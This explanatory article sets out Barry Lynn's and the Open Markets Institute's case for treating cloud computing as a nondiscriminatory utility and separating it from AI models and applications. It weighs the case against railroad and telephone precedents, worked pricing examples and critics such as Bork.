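# Barry Lynn's case for breaking up and regulating AI infrastructure as a utility

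## Who is Barry Lynn, and what does he mean by competition policy?

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist who writes about monopoly and runs the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C. He wants governments to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through competition policy, his term for all the law that shapes how companies compete and hold power. In November 2023, he and two colleagues proposed requiring dominant technology companies to treat all their customers alike. They also proposed making cloud computing, the renting out of computing power from large data centers, a regulated utility that the largest of those companies could not own. The proposals apply to AI an argument about power that Lynn had developed over two decades of writing about chip factories, Walmart, bookselling and online platforms.

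### From supply chains to monopoly

Lynn came to the subject through business reporting. He earned an English degree at Columbia University, worked in South America as a correspondent for the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, and then ran *Global Business*, a magazine for executives who were moving production abroad. In an autobiographical essay, Washington Monthly's *Resurrecting the Rebel Alliance* (2025), he traces his thinking to an earthquake in Taiwan in September 1999. The quake didn't damage the island's semiconductor plants and only delayed deliveries, but within days factories in California, Texas, Germany and Japan had shut for lack of chips. Most were running again in two weeks. Lynn concluded that an industry once spread among more than a dozen manufacturers on three continents had come to depend on a single place, and that a worse earthquake, a blockade or a pandemic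 could stop production around the world.

Lynn recalls that when he took this to officials in Washington, their economists told him it could not be entirely true, because companies would not run such a risk without a backup. This is his own account, given a quarter of a century later, and he names none of the economists. It helps explain why, in his later work, he has little patience with economic models and pays close attention to where things are physically made.

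Lynn published his first book, *End of the Line*, in 2005. *Cornered* (2010) dealt with monopoly inside the United States. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the book's main influence was Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who helped shape President Woodrow Wilson's antitrust program. In *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), Lynn turned to Amazon, Google and Facebook, and attributed their power to their freedom to give each person different information, prices and services. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found the book persuasive but thin on practical steps.

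Lynn did much of this work at New America, a Washington think tank where he spent 15 years, according to ProMarket's *Barry Lynn* page. His group split from New America in 2017 and became the independent Open Markets Institute. He is the institute's executive director, according to its profile of him.

Lynn now has a movement behind him. In "The Antitrust Revolution," the cover essay of *Harper's* in October 2024, he took some credit for starting that revolution. *The Antitrust Theory of Everything* (2026), an Atlantic article critical of Lynn, concedes that his claim is more or less correct and calls him the intellectual godfather of the neo-Brandeisians, the lawyers and officials who want to revive Brandeis's approach. It also complains that the movement blames corporate consolidation for everything that has gone wrong in the country, a criticism worth keeping in mind when considering AI.

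### Monopoly as private government

Lynn's broader argument depends on a claim in his March 2021 testimony to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (Lynn, 2021). He gave more weight to a monopoly's power to treat customers differently than to high prices, the usual complaint against monopolies. A company has this power when it controls something others cannot do without and the law leaves it free to discriminate among them. It can serve one customer promptly and keep another waiting, or raise one customer's price, for any reason it likes, including something the customer said in public. Customers learn to do and say whatever keeps the supply coming. On Lynn's account, the company then governs them, and its whim replaces law. He had already written of "private corporate governments" in *Cornered*.

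Discrimination matters as much here as monopoly. A monopolist that must serve everyone on the same published terms may still charge too much, but it has to overcharge everyone and cannot single out a critic. A government could therefore remove much of the political danger without a breakup if it imposed a nondiscrimination rule, which requires a company to offer every customer the same service on the same terms. Lynn accepts that breakups sometimes destroy value. He told Fitch that splitting Google's search engine into ten parts could lose much of what makes it useful, and that equal treatment was the better tool for such networks.

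His example in the Senate was the chip shortage of the time, which had halted assembly lines at General Motors, Ford and Volkswagen. Lynn put most of the blame on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had gained a monopoly on making high-end chips. He said TSMC had chosen not to build enough capacity for all its potential customers, because it could earn more by making them compete for a limited supply. He was most interested in how the victims behaved. Even the largest manufacturers begged for chips in private but kept quiet in public, because they feared TSMC would punish complaints by shifting scarce supplies to a rival. He saw the same fear in book publishers who depend on Amazon and in news publishers who depend on Google and Facebook.

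Lynn's example illustrates his argument better than it supports it. He named no executive who had kept quiet out of fear, and companies may also stay silent because they are satisfied with their supplier or bound by a confidential contract. The shortage also had other causes. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and many of the chips they later lacked were older and cheaper, not high-end. But the incentive he describes is real enough, because a buyer has good reason not to complain about its only possible supplier when that supplier can reorder the queue at will.

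The *Harper's* essay compares companies such as Google and Amazon to a king. Hendrix (2024), in *From King James to Google*, asked Lynn what made these companies the same as a tyrant. Lynn answered that James I of England prided himself on being able to "make and unmake" his subjects by granting them the right to trade and taking it away again. The English fought through the 17th century for a rule of law that would force the crown to treat people alike. Lynn said that Google and Amazon, and in certain ways Facebook and Microsoft, have a similar power today within the realms they control. That qualification matters because a technology company's customers can sometimes switch to a competitor, while James's subjects could not easily leave his rule. The strength of the comparison in any given market therefore depends on how hard it is to leave.

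### Competition policy and the quarrel with Bork

If the harm is political, antitrust law alone will not address all of it. Antitrust law covers monopolization, harmful mergers and agreements that restrain trade, and two federal agencies do most of the enforcement in the United States. Lynn asked the senators to treat it as one part of competition policy, along with trade policy, patent policy and the industrial policies that serve national security, and to run all of these as a single system. He argued that almost every federal agency has some power over competition, including the Treasury, the Defense Department, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Communications Commission. Some can limit the size of a business, while others can restrict its conduct or subsidize a rival. The wider definition is useful in the case of the Taiwanese foundries, because tariffs and subsidies can do much more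 than an American antitrust court to change where the world's chips are made.

Lynn's model is the set of reforms that Wilson and Brandeis put through in 1913 and 1914, which included the Federal Trade Commission, the Clayton Antitrust Act, the Federal Reserve, tariff reform and a first breakup of the telephone company AT&T. Lynn says the two men meant the new agencies only to disperse power, not to concentrate control of the economy in the president's hands, which he believes Theodore Roosevelt wanted.

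Lynn thinks competition policy should first protect individual liberty and the stability of democratic institutions, with cheap goods a welcome but secondary benefit. He calls liberalism "the art of structuring power," in a line quoted in the Open Markets Institute's summary of the *Harper's* essay. This view puts him at odds with Robert Bork, the legal scholar whose 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* did more than any other to turn American antitrust toward efficiency. Lynn argues that Bork, the judge and scholar Richard Posner and their allies narrowed the law to a single economic test, discredited nondiscrimination rules as wasteful and left officials unable to see concentrated power. He has been less consistent about their motives. He told the Senate it would be wrong to speculate, but in the interview with Fitch he described the movement as scholars working for would-be monopolists.

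Bork had a serious case. In the 1960s the Supreme Court ruled against mergers between quite small competitors, including two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had less than a tenth of the city's grocery sales. Bork argued that such decisions protected weak companies from competition at shoppers' expense. Companies often grow because they make things more cheaply, and combining two stages of production under one owner often saves money. Even charging different prices can help buyers, since a seller allowed to offer discounts can serve people who would otherwise go without. He also argued that courts have no common measure for weighing liberty, community, small business and low prices together, so the outcome would depend on the judge. Bork wanted courts to ask only whether a merger or practice left consumers better off, though he would still have outlawed price-fixing and mergers that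 came close to creating a monopoly.

Lynn's answer to the point about judges is bright-line rules, such as fixed limits on market share. He offered the Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines as a rough model. Officials would settle the balance between liberty and price once, when they set the limits, and judges would only have to apply them. But fixed limits will also stop some harmless mergers, which was Bork's original complaint about the 1960s.

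The dispute over prices and wages is largely about facts. Lynn cited the economist John Kwoka for the finding that many basic goods and services had become much more expensive despite decades of policy meant to make them cheaper, and José Azar for the finding that monopolists had pushed wages down by 20% or more in most industries and regions. If lax enforcement caused those losses, they are evidence against it even by a standard close to Bork's own. The deeper disagreement is over harms that prices don't reflect, such as a carmaker's fear of its supplier or the fragility of an industry that depends on one foundry. Someone who shares Bork's view can say that such harms are real but belong to other branches of law, such as those on national security or lobbying. Lynn partly concedes this by including those branches in his wide definition of competition policy, but he does not accept an antitrust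 law that ignores power altogether.

### The AI layers and the 2023 report

The AI industry has four layers, each built on the one below. Chips do the calculating. Cloud companies fill data centers with chips and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models, such as Google's Gemini, and people use the models through applications. A company that owns businesses at two or more layers is vertically integrated. The table follows Asad Ramzanali's account of who owned what at the start of 2026, given in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. Ramzanali is not one of Lynn's colleagues.

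| Company | Chips | Cloud (share of revenue) | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Designs its own | Amazon Web Services (29%) | Own models, including Nova Act; stake in Anthropic | Online store, smart-home devices |
| Microsoft | Designs some of its own | Azure (20%) | Own models; stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Office, Outlook, GitHub |
| Google | Designs its own | Google Cloud (13%) | Gemini; stake in Anthropic | Search, Maps, Drive |
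| Nvidia | Largest chip designer | Some cloud services; stake in the cloud company CoreWeave | Stake in OpenAI | – |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are present at every layer and together take 62% of the world's cloud revenue. They also own stakes in independent developers, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic, that rent computing power from them and compete with their models. A stake ties the companies less closely than full ownership would, but it still gives the cloud company an interest in which of its customers does well.

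None of the three dominates cloud computing the way TSMC dominates high-end chips, and a developer unhappy with one cloud can in principle move to another. Lynn's argument about private government applies here only if moving is difficult in practice. Ramzanali gives some reason to think it is, noting that cloud companies charge customers "egress fees" for taking their data elsewhere and that regulators in several countries have found the cost of switching artificially high. "Gatekeeper" suits these companies better than "monopolist" because a market can have more than one. A gatekeeper is a company that others must go through to reach customers or obtain an essential service.

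Lynn discusses AI briefly in a 2025 essay for Washington Monthly. He warns of an AI-powered surveillance state, which he calls the aim of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. He also warns of oligarchs who impose AI systems of control on a society too complex for them while creating new chokepoints. His detailed program is in *AI in the Public Interest*, which he wrote with Karina Montoya and Max von Thun, the director of the Open Markets Institute's European office. The institute published it on November 15, 2023. At an event that day, Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said big technology companies owned or controlled most of what it takes to dominate AI, from semiconductors to the user interface, according to the AI Now Institute's page *The AI Supply Chain*.

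The three authors would have regulators use existing law first and put threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions at the top of the list. They propose, among other things, to:

- ban all discrimination by powerful gatekeepers in the delivery of essential services;
- recognize cloud computing as essential infrastructure, take it out of the ownership and control of the largest gatekeepers, and regulate it as a public utility;
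- treat the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public, with rules on access that serve the public interest;
- enforce copyright aggressively against gatekeepers that misuse the work of authors and publishers;
- reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which gatekeepers have sought control of AI development, and block similar deals in future.

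## What would it mean to regulate AI infrastructure like a railway or telephone network?

Lynn would start with the first item on that list, the ban on discrimination by gatekeepers, and would apply an old rule. He told the Senate in 2021 that a company that controls an essential service should give everyone the same service at the same price, in the order they arrive. The price should be public, so that customers can see that nobody is paying less. Three years later he told Hendrix more bluntly that big corporations have to wait in line behind family businesses. A common carrier is a business that must by law serve all comers without discrimination. Railroads and telephone companies are the classic cases, and the 2023 report proposes similar duties for cloud companies.

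### From the railroads to the internet

Lynn traces such rules back to Roman times and says Americans applied them to almost every powerful provider of essential services from the 1830s to the 1980s. His main example is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts that before the Act, railroads set prices as they pleased and secretly gave lower rates to big shippers such as Standard Oil. The Act required railroads to publish their rates, banned secret rebates and undue preference, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. It worked slowly, as railroads went on paying rebates for years and the commission had no firm power to cap a rate until 1906. The Act also did not literally require railroads to serve customers in order of arrival. Lynn uses that rule to explain what equal treatment means when there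 is not enough for everyone.

In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act extended the system to telegraph and telephone companies, and in 1934 Congress put the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in charge of regulating them. Lynn's most recent example is the FCC's Open Internet Order of 2015, which treated broadband providers as common carriers. It barred them from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling faster delivery to websites.

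The FCC repealed the order in December 2017, more than three years before Lynn cited it to the Senate. The commission adopted similar rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the law did not allow the FCC to regulate broadband in this way. An agency that applies an old statute to a new industry can lose that power after an election or a lawsuit, so a lasting rule for the cloud would probably need a new act of Congress.

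Lynn stressed at an Open Markets Institute event in November 2023 that nondiscrimination should come first and lay the groundwork for other antimonopoly measures, according to the institute's *Our First Event on AI Brought Together Policy Experts, Journalists, Creators*. This is the institute's paraphrase, and it leaves unclear whether he meant first in time or first in importance. He gave Hendrix a historical reason that fits either reading. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act three years before the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, and Lynn regards the earlier law as more fundamental. Starting with nondiscrimination is also practical, because a breakup can take years in court and customers need protection in the meantime.

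### Sharing out scarce computing power

To see what the rule would do, suppose a cloud company has 100 units of computing capacity to rent out. Two rival model developers first ask for 40 units each, and then the company's own AI team asks for 60. The requests total 140 units, so at least one of the three will get less than it asked for.

If the company can favor itself, its own team gets all 60 units and the two rivals share the remaining 40. If it has to serve customers in order of arrival, each rival gets 40 and its own team gets 20. The rivals can then train the models they planned, and the company's team has to wait or rent elsewhere.

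The total is 100 units either way, so the rule spreads the shortage without adding capacity. It might affect later investment, though the direction is hard to predict. A company whose own team is 40 units short has a new reason to build data centers, but less reason if its rivals can claim the added capacity.

The result also depends on who requests capacity first. A company knows before its customers when new capacity will open, and it could tip off its own team. The team would then take 60 units, the first rival 40 and the second rival none, leaving the second rival worse off than under open favoritism. A regulator would have to control how the company announces capacity and how far ahead anyone can reserve it.

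| How the company allocates 100 units | First rival (wants 40) | Second rival (wants 40) | Own team (wants 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It favors its own team | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Order of arrival, rivals first | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Order of arrival, own team first | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| In proportion to requests (rounded) | 29 | 29 | 43 |

Sharing in proportion to requests avoids the race to be first but rewards exaggeration. If the company's team doubled its request to 120 units, it would get 60 and leave 20 for each rival, exactly as under favoritism. The Interstate Commerce Commission faced this problem when railroads ran short of coal cars. It approved dividing the cars among mines by rated capacity, which a mine could not inflate just by asking for more. It also made railroads count the cars that carried their own fuel, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 1910. A cloud regulator could borrow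 both ideas, although rating a coal mine is much easier than judging how much computing power a new model should get.

How often cloud companies favor themselves is less certain. Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a July 2025 submission to the European Union (EU), asserts that the largest providers give priority to their own models and those of their partners, but it gives no figures on waiting times or refused requests. The incentive is clear, but a regulator would need the companies' allocation records to know how much harm this favoritism does.

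### The duties of a cloud utility

Equal access is only part of what a utility owes its customers. Lynn's colleagues Max von Thun and Claire Lavin wrote a fuller plan, which the institute published in May 2025. As summarized in Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, it would put cloud infrastructure under a dedicated regulator with the power to enforce several duties:

- regular audits, and stress tests of how a provider would cope with a serious failure;
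- interoperability, so that software and services on different clouds can work together;
- data portability, so that customers can take their data to another provider;
- comprehensive environmental reporting;
- access for all comers on fair, transparent and nondiscriminatory terms.

To make portability cheap in practice, the July 2025 submission proposes banning egress fees and data formats that work on only one cloud. It would start with interoperability between providers' basic computing services and later extend to software that runs on several clouds at once.

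Audits and stress tests address the fragility that first led Lynn to study monopoly. The institute's main example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, fits poorly because the fault lay in a security company's software update, not in a cloud provider's data centers. The submission also cites a better example, the Google Cloud failure of June 2025, which disrupted Spotify and the internet company Cloudflare. According to an article in ProMarket, antitrust law punishes abuses of market power but cannot require resilience. Regulators do, however, require telephone companies to maintain backup power and report outages. A cloud regulator could impose such duties even on a provider that treated every customer fairly.

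The plan is vaguer about prices. The institute's summary calls for fair terms but gives no formula and doesn't name anyone to set the rates. The law professor Teachout (2025) says in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* that the plan includes rate regulation. Von Thun's Financial Times article, *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, asks only for "transparent, consistent pricing." The July submission is the most exact. Providers would have to post their prices and terms, offer them to everyone, and show that the prices are proportionate to costs. They could not tailor discounts or credits to individual customers.

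That would change the business considerably. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes a market in which the largest providers hand out cloud credits and privately negotiate discounts with customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A young AI company that now gets free credits could lose them. A published volume discount, open to anyone who buys enough, might still be legal under the submission's wording, but the biggest customers would then pay less per unit, which Lynn's "same price" seems to rule out. He has not explained how he would treat bulk buyers.

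Even equal prices can squeeze rivals. Suppose the cloud company in the example doubles its rate for everyone, including its own AI team. The team's extra payments stay within the company, while rivals lose the money they pay. Requiring prices to be tied to costs deals with this better than a posted price alone, but the regulator then has to work out what a unit of computing power costs. This is one reason the 2025 plan would also make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses.

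It is also unclear which companies the rules would cover. The institute's summary refers to "systemically important cloud providers" without setting a threshold. It says Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. Ramzanali cites a February 2024 estimate that they have two-thirds of the market, and adds that they run about six in ten of the world's AI data centers. At the start of 2026, he put their share of revenue at 62%. None of these figures measures how much choice a developer has when it needs thousands of the newest chips at once.

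The EU is already considering which cloud businesses to regulate. Its Digital Markets Act places special duties on companies designated as gatekeepers. On June 25, 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses qualify, but it did not include Google's in that decision. Cloud computing meets neither of the Act's thresholds for numbers of users, so the Commission has to prove that each business is an important gateway with an entrenched position. *Clouded Judgment*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group skeptical of such intervention, argues that the Commission has mistaken size for gatekeeper status. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported a draft decision, but the decision was still pending in early December, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers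 Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Lynn's institute supports designation but concedes that the Act's duties would probably need changing to suit the cloud.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two law professors outside the institute, propose equal-access rules for more of the AI layers. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. The same duty could apply to developers of the large general-purpose models that others use to build applications, and to companies that store training data. Cloud providers would publish uniform prices, as railroads once filed their rates, and in some cases a regulator could set them. The professors also suggest shared training, in which competitors improve a common model while each keeps its own data.

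They acknowledge that nondiscrimination is hard to police because regulators must either monitor a company's conduct or rely on complaints from businesses that may be afraid to complain. If customers are as frightened of their suppliers as Lynn told the Senate, a regulator that waits for complaints will receive few. The scheme would therefore need routine audits of who asked for capacity, when they asked and what they got.

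### Who owns the data?

Access to computing power is not enough to build a competing service if one company holds the data. The 2023 report proposed treating such data as public, and Lynn explained his own reasoning to Hendrix the following year. Google tracks people with Android phones as they drive and walk. Governments traditionally collected this kind of information to decide where to add a lane or a traffic light. Google searches also gave early warning of some aspects of the pandemic. Lynn calls much of this data "essentially public in nature," because it records how the public as a whole behaves, and concludes that it belongs to the public.

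That conclusion is stronger for some data than for others. A count of the cars crossing a bridge describes the public, but the records used to make the count can reveal where one driver sleeps and which doctor she visits. She may reasonably want neither Google nor the public to have those records.

Lynn recognizes the danger. He said opening the data safely to researchers, other businesses and the public would take years and require new institutions, but Google could be barred "tomorrow" from using it to manipulate people.

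The remedy Lynn presents as quick may take longer than he suggests. In the same answer, he went from proposing a ban on using data to manipulate people to proposing that Google not have the data at all. A ban on manipulation would need a definition that holds up in court. Barring Google from having the data is simpler but would also disable useful services, such as live traffic maps. For AI, either ban would come late, because a model already trained on the data keeps what it has learned unless a court or regulator orders the company to delete it.

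Lynn was speaking about the government's case against Google's search monopoly, in which the court chose the slower remedy. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, overseen by a technical committee. The committee supports Lynn's point that opening data requires new institutions, but Mehta let Google keep using the data and did not impose the quick ban that Lynn wanted first.

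### Rival networks and natural monopoly

Two experts on telephone regulation, Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski, criticized the telephone precedent in 2025, arguing that rules giving competitors access to telephone networks did less for competition than rival networks did. The history of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 supports their argument. The act required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. Newcomers signed up millions of customers over leased lines, but the courts rejected the broadest version of the rules, and many of those businesses shrank or disappeared. Meanwhile, households moved to cable and mobile companies that had built their own networks.

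In the invented example, a second cloud company with 40 spare units would end the shortage without any rule about queues. A rule that lets rivals rent cheaply from the first company might discourage someone from building the second. This objection is a serious one if the main problem with AI infrastructure is that there is too little of it.

But rival networks needed access rules too. A new telephone company is of little use if its customers cannot call anyone on the old one. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that the law required telephone companies to connect with one another and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Leasing has also led companies to build their own networks in some places. In France, the internet provider Free began by leasing the former state monopoly's copper lines and later built fiber and mobile networks. The American experience is much stronger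 evidence against low regulated lease prices than against requirements for interoperability, portability or a posted price that the provider sets itself.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski judge access rules by how much competition they produced, but Lynn's goal is to protect people who depend on a network from arbitrary treatment by its owner. Telephone customers had that protection for decades with hardly any competition, because the monopoly had to connect every caller on equal terms. But a customer with three good alternatives is safer than one who relies on a regulator, so the two goals overlap more than Lynn's emphasis suggests.

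A 2026 article in the *Minnesota Law Review* raises another objection, that AI is not a natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. For example, a second railroad between two small towns wastes money by duplicating the first one's track. Economists have traditionally used this reasoning to justify letting one company serve a market and regulating its prices.

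Narechania has argued that machine learning has some characteristics of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive and serving one more user is comparatively cheap, which favors a company with many users. Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell competing models. The cloud looks even less like a railroad track, because a provider that wants to double its capacity has to buy roughly twice as many chips. Data centers cost enough to keep out small companies, but several large ones can still compete. Teachout reports that even the 2025 plan by the institute's colleagues calls concentration in the cloud very likely but not inevitable.

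If the objection is right, it weakens the case for regulators to set cloud prices more than the case for nondiscrimination, which has never depended on natural monopoly. The common law required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve all comers even when a competitor stood nearby. Standard Oil won its rebates partly because several railroads were competing for its freight, while small shippers with only one line to choose from paid full price. Competition for the biggest customers can produce the discrimination Lynn objects to.

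Railroad history also suggests that the equal pricing Lynn wants could weaken competition. When there are only a few sellers, competition often starts with secret discounts, and the railroads supported a 1903 law against rebates because rebates cut into their income. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had to post their prices and charge everyone the same, each could see and match the others' prices and would have less reason to undercut them. The institute's demand that prices reflect costs is meant to prevent this, but it brings back the price regulation that is hardest to justify in a market with several suppliers. Making it cheap to switch clouds is less risky because it gives small customers some of the bargaining power that big ones already have.

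## Why separate cloud companies from AI models and applications?

Cheap switching helps customers who have a better supplier to switch to. It helps AI developers less, because their main possible suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell their own models. Lynn's answer to this kind of conflict predates his interest in AI. In 2021 he told the Senate that American law used to keep powerful intermediaries and banks out of their customers' lines of business. He said the basic rule was that a firm that provides services to other firms "should not compete with its customers." He did not apply this rule to AI.

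The closest precedent, which Lynn did not mention, is the "commodities clause" of 1906. Some railroads owned coal mines and competed with independent mines that depended on their trains, so Congress forbade railroads to carry goods they had produced themselves, apart from timber. Railroads already had to charge every shipper the published rate, but Congress had decided that this was not enough.

### Equal prices, unequal costs

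Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company $1 to supply, and the company charges everyone $2, including its own model team.

| Per hour of computing | Rival developer | Owner's model team | Same team after separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Profit that stays in the group | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Real cost | $2 | $1 | $2 |

If one hour of computing handles one customer's order, the rival loses money at any price below $2. The cloud owner can charge $1.50 and still make 50 cents overall, even though its model team records a loss. A regulator who checked only whether the rival and the model team paid the same price for computing would find nothing wrong.

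But the advantage is often smaller than $1. If the rival rents from the same cloud, the owner already earns $1 an hour from that rival's business, so taking the customer at $1.50 means giving up $1 to earn 50 cents. Similarly, when the cloud is full, the company gives up a $2 sale for each hour its own team uses. Undercutting is immediately profitable when the cloud has spare capacity and the customer is new or comes from a developer on another cloud. Otherwise, it is profitable only if the rival eventually gives up and the owner can raise its price.

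If the cloud company had to sell its model business, the team would actually pay $2, like everyone else. The cloud company also could not favor an in-house team by giving it new chips first or telling it what other customers are building. Such favors are harder to detect than an unequal price, and they are the better argument for separation.

Lynn's colleagues Von Thun and Hanley (2024) argue in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* that companies easily evade orders about their conduct and that those orders soon become outdated as markets change. They point out that the EU fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for breaking its promise to show Windows users a choice of browsers. They also admit that antitrust cases are slow. The European Commission took seven years to rule on Google's favoritism toward its own shopping service, and the appeals lasted until September 2024.

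### How far the split would go

The 2023 report that Lynn co-wrote proposes removing cloud computing from the largest gatekeepers' control. A Tech Policy Press article on the AI supply chain describes the proposal more broadly, as a rule against one company controlling both cloud computing and the applications that depend on it.

The two versions could have different results. If Amazon sold Amazon Web Services, the first version would still let the newly independent cloud company develop models and compete with its own customers. The second would stop it from offering applications, but would cover models only if it banned them explicitly. Structural separation is a rule that forbids one company from owning businesses at two specified layers, so a sale achieves it only if the law also stops the buyer, or the business itself, from recombining the layers.

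The 2025 cloud report, by von Thun and Lavin, proposes requiring the dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently. According to the Open Markets Institute summary, this is meant to stop cloud providers from favoring other services they own and from using products such as operating systems to lock customers into their clouds. The concern about lock-in has some official support. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's licensing terms, which made its software more expensive to run on rival clouds, were harming competition.

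Von Thun has gone further when writing or speaking for himself. At a November 2023 Open Markets Institute event, he called for "structural separation of AI companies," according to the institute's account. A year later, he and Hanley described three possible splits: cloud computing from AI services, large general-purpose models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing. They would use separation "where necessary" to guarantee access to essential inputs, and would bar the separated businesses from recombining.

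Lynn's principle that no firm should compete with the customers it serves implies a full split between models and applications, though he did not ask for one in his testimony and the 2023 report's main recommendations do not include one. OpenAI sells its models to companies that build applications and competes with them through ChatGPT. Anthropic sells models to makers of programming tools and competes with them through Claude Code. Under Lynn's principle, both companies would have to give up one side of the business.

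The institute has moved closer to that position by treating leading models as something other businesses depend on. Its *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act* says OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have almost become "AI infrastructure." But a model is harder to separate from its application than a railroad is from a coal mine. A basic chatbot is a model with a text box, so a rule that barred model developers from offering applications would have to define how much software turns a model into an application.

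Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes a milder alternative to separation, neutrality rules to stop developers from using their control of a model against customers that compete with them. Developers could keep their applications under such rules, but a regulator would again have to detect subtle favoritism.

### Undoing the partnerships

A cloud company could sell its model team and still favor a developer in which it owned shares. The 2023 report therefore proposes undoing such investments and partnerships too. Amazon's 2023 agreement with Anthropic shows why these deals worry the Open Markets Institute. Von Thun (2023) described the terms in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*. Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and Anthropic would build its models on Amazon's cloud and chips. Amazon's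 engineers would get privileged access to those models. In a 2025 submission on the White House's AI plans, the institute said such partnerships "act as de facto mergers."

The railroads found a similar way around a separation rule. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that the commodities clause did not stop a railroad from carrying coal mined by a company in which it merely owned shares. Courts took another decade to narrow the loophole. A law that separated cloud companies from AI developers would need to cover minority stakes from the start.

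European merger law has had trouble with these deals. Von Thun and Hanley recount that Germany's competition authority thought Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, but could not review the partnership because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, the European Commission concluded that this was a merger but was too small for it to investigate. The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's sales were too low. In March 2025 it closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control.

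Von Thun and Hanley would let the EU review any deal that gives a company "material" influence over another, a lower bar than the current standard of "decisive" influence. They would also have regulators consider mass hiring, large transfers of data and obligations to use a partner's technology. American merger law already covers minority stakes, but anyone challenging a deal still has to show a likely effect on competition.

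The partnerships have since become larger and less exclusive. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft took a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. It signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon a few days later, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic, whose early backers included Amazon and Google, accepted investments from Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 and promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

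The two developers therefore depend less on a single cloud than they did in 2023, which weakens the claim that one partner controls them. But Amazon and Microsoft now have a financial interest in both developers, so they may gain less when one developer takes business from the other. A regulator could address that by making the cloud companies sell their shares. It could keep the computing contracts in place, because canceling them might leave a developer without the machines it needs.

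### Robotaxis, agents and public shares

In late 2026, the Open Markets Institute's *Right of Way* (2026) extended the institute's argument for separation to transportation. It calls for breaking up Waymo and Google Maps, both owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and warns that robotaxi monopolies threaten public transit, local democracy and people's freedom to move. Lynn's principle fits this case fairly well, because other ride services use Google's maps while Waymo competes for their passengers. But the robotaxi monopoly is mostly a forecast, since Waymo still competes with human drivers and other robotaxi companies. The evidence of dependence is therefore stronger for Google Maps than for Waymo.

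The institute also worries about AI agents, programs that can shop, book appointments and send messages on a person's behalf. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, institute researcher George Colville (2026) warns that a dominant agent could become a new kind of gatekeeper, charging merchants excessive commissions and steering its users toward advertisers. An accompanying chart lists 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on, and 18 for Microsoft's. Colville says the risks are lower where people can easily change agents. The Open Markets Institute's full report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), treats concentrated control of agents as a danger to democracy as well as to markets.

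Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, proposed a remedy that would not require a breakup. According to the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The first option would protect people better, because learning that an agent earns a commission on what it buys does little to help a user who can't find an equally good alternative.

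Europe has started by requiring Google to open 11 features of its Android phone software to rival AI services, under a European Commission decision of July 16, 2026 that Bologa (2026) describes in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*. Google keeps both Android and its own assistant. Bologa supports more choice but cautions that an assistant able to read email and a calendar gives another company access to private information. Separating models from operating systems, as von Thun and Hanley suggest, would remove Google's reason to favor its own assistant, but users would still have to trust whichever company ran the assistant they chose.

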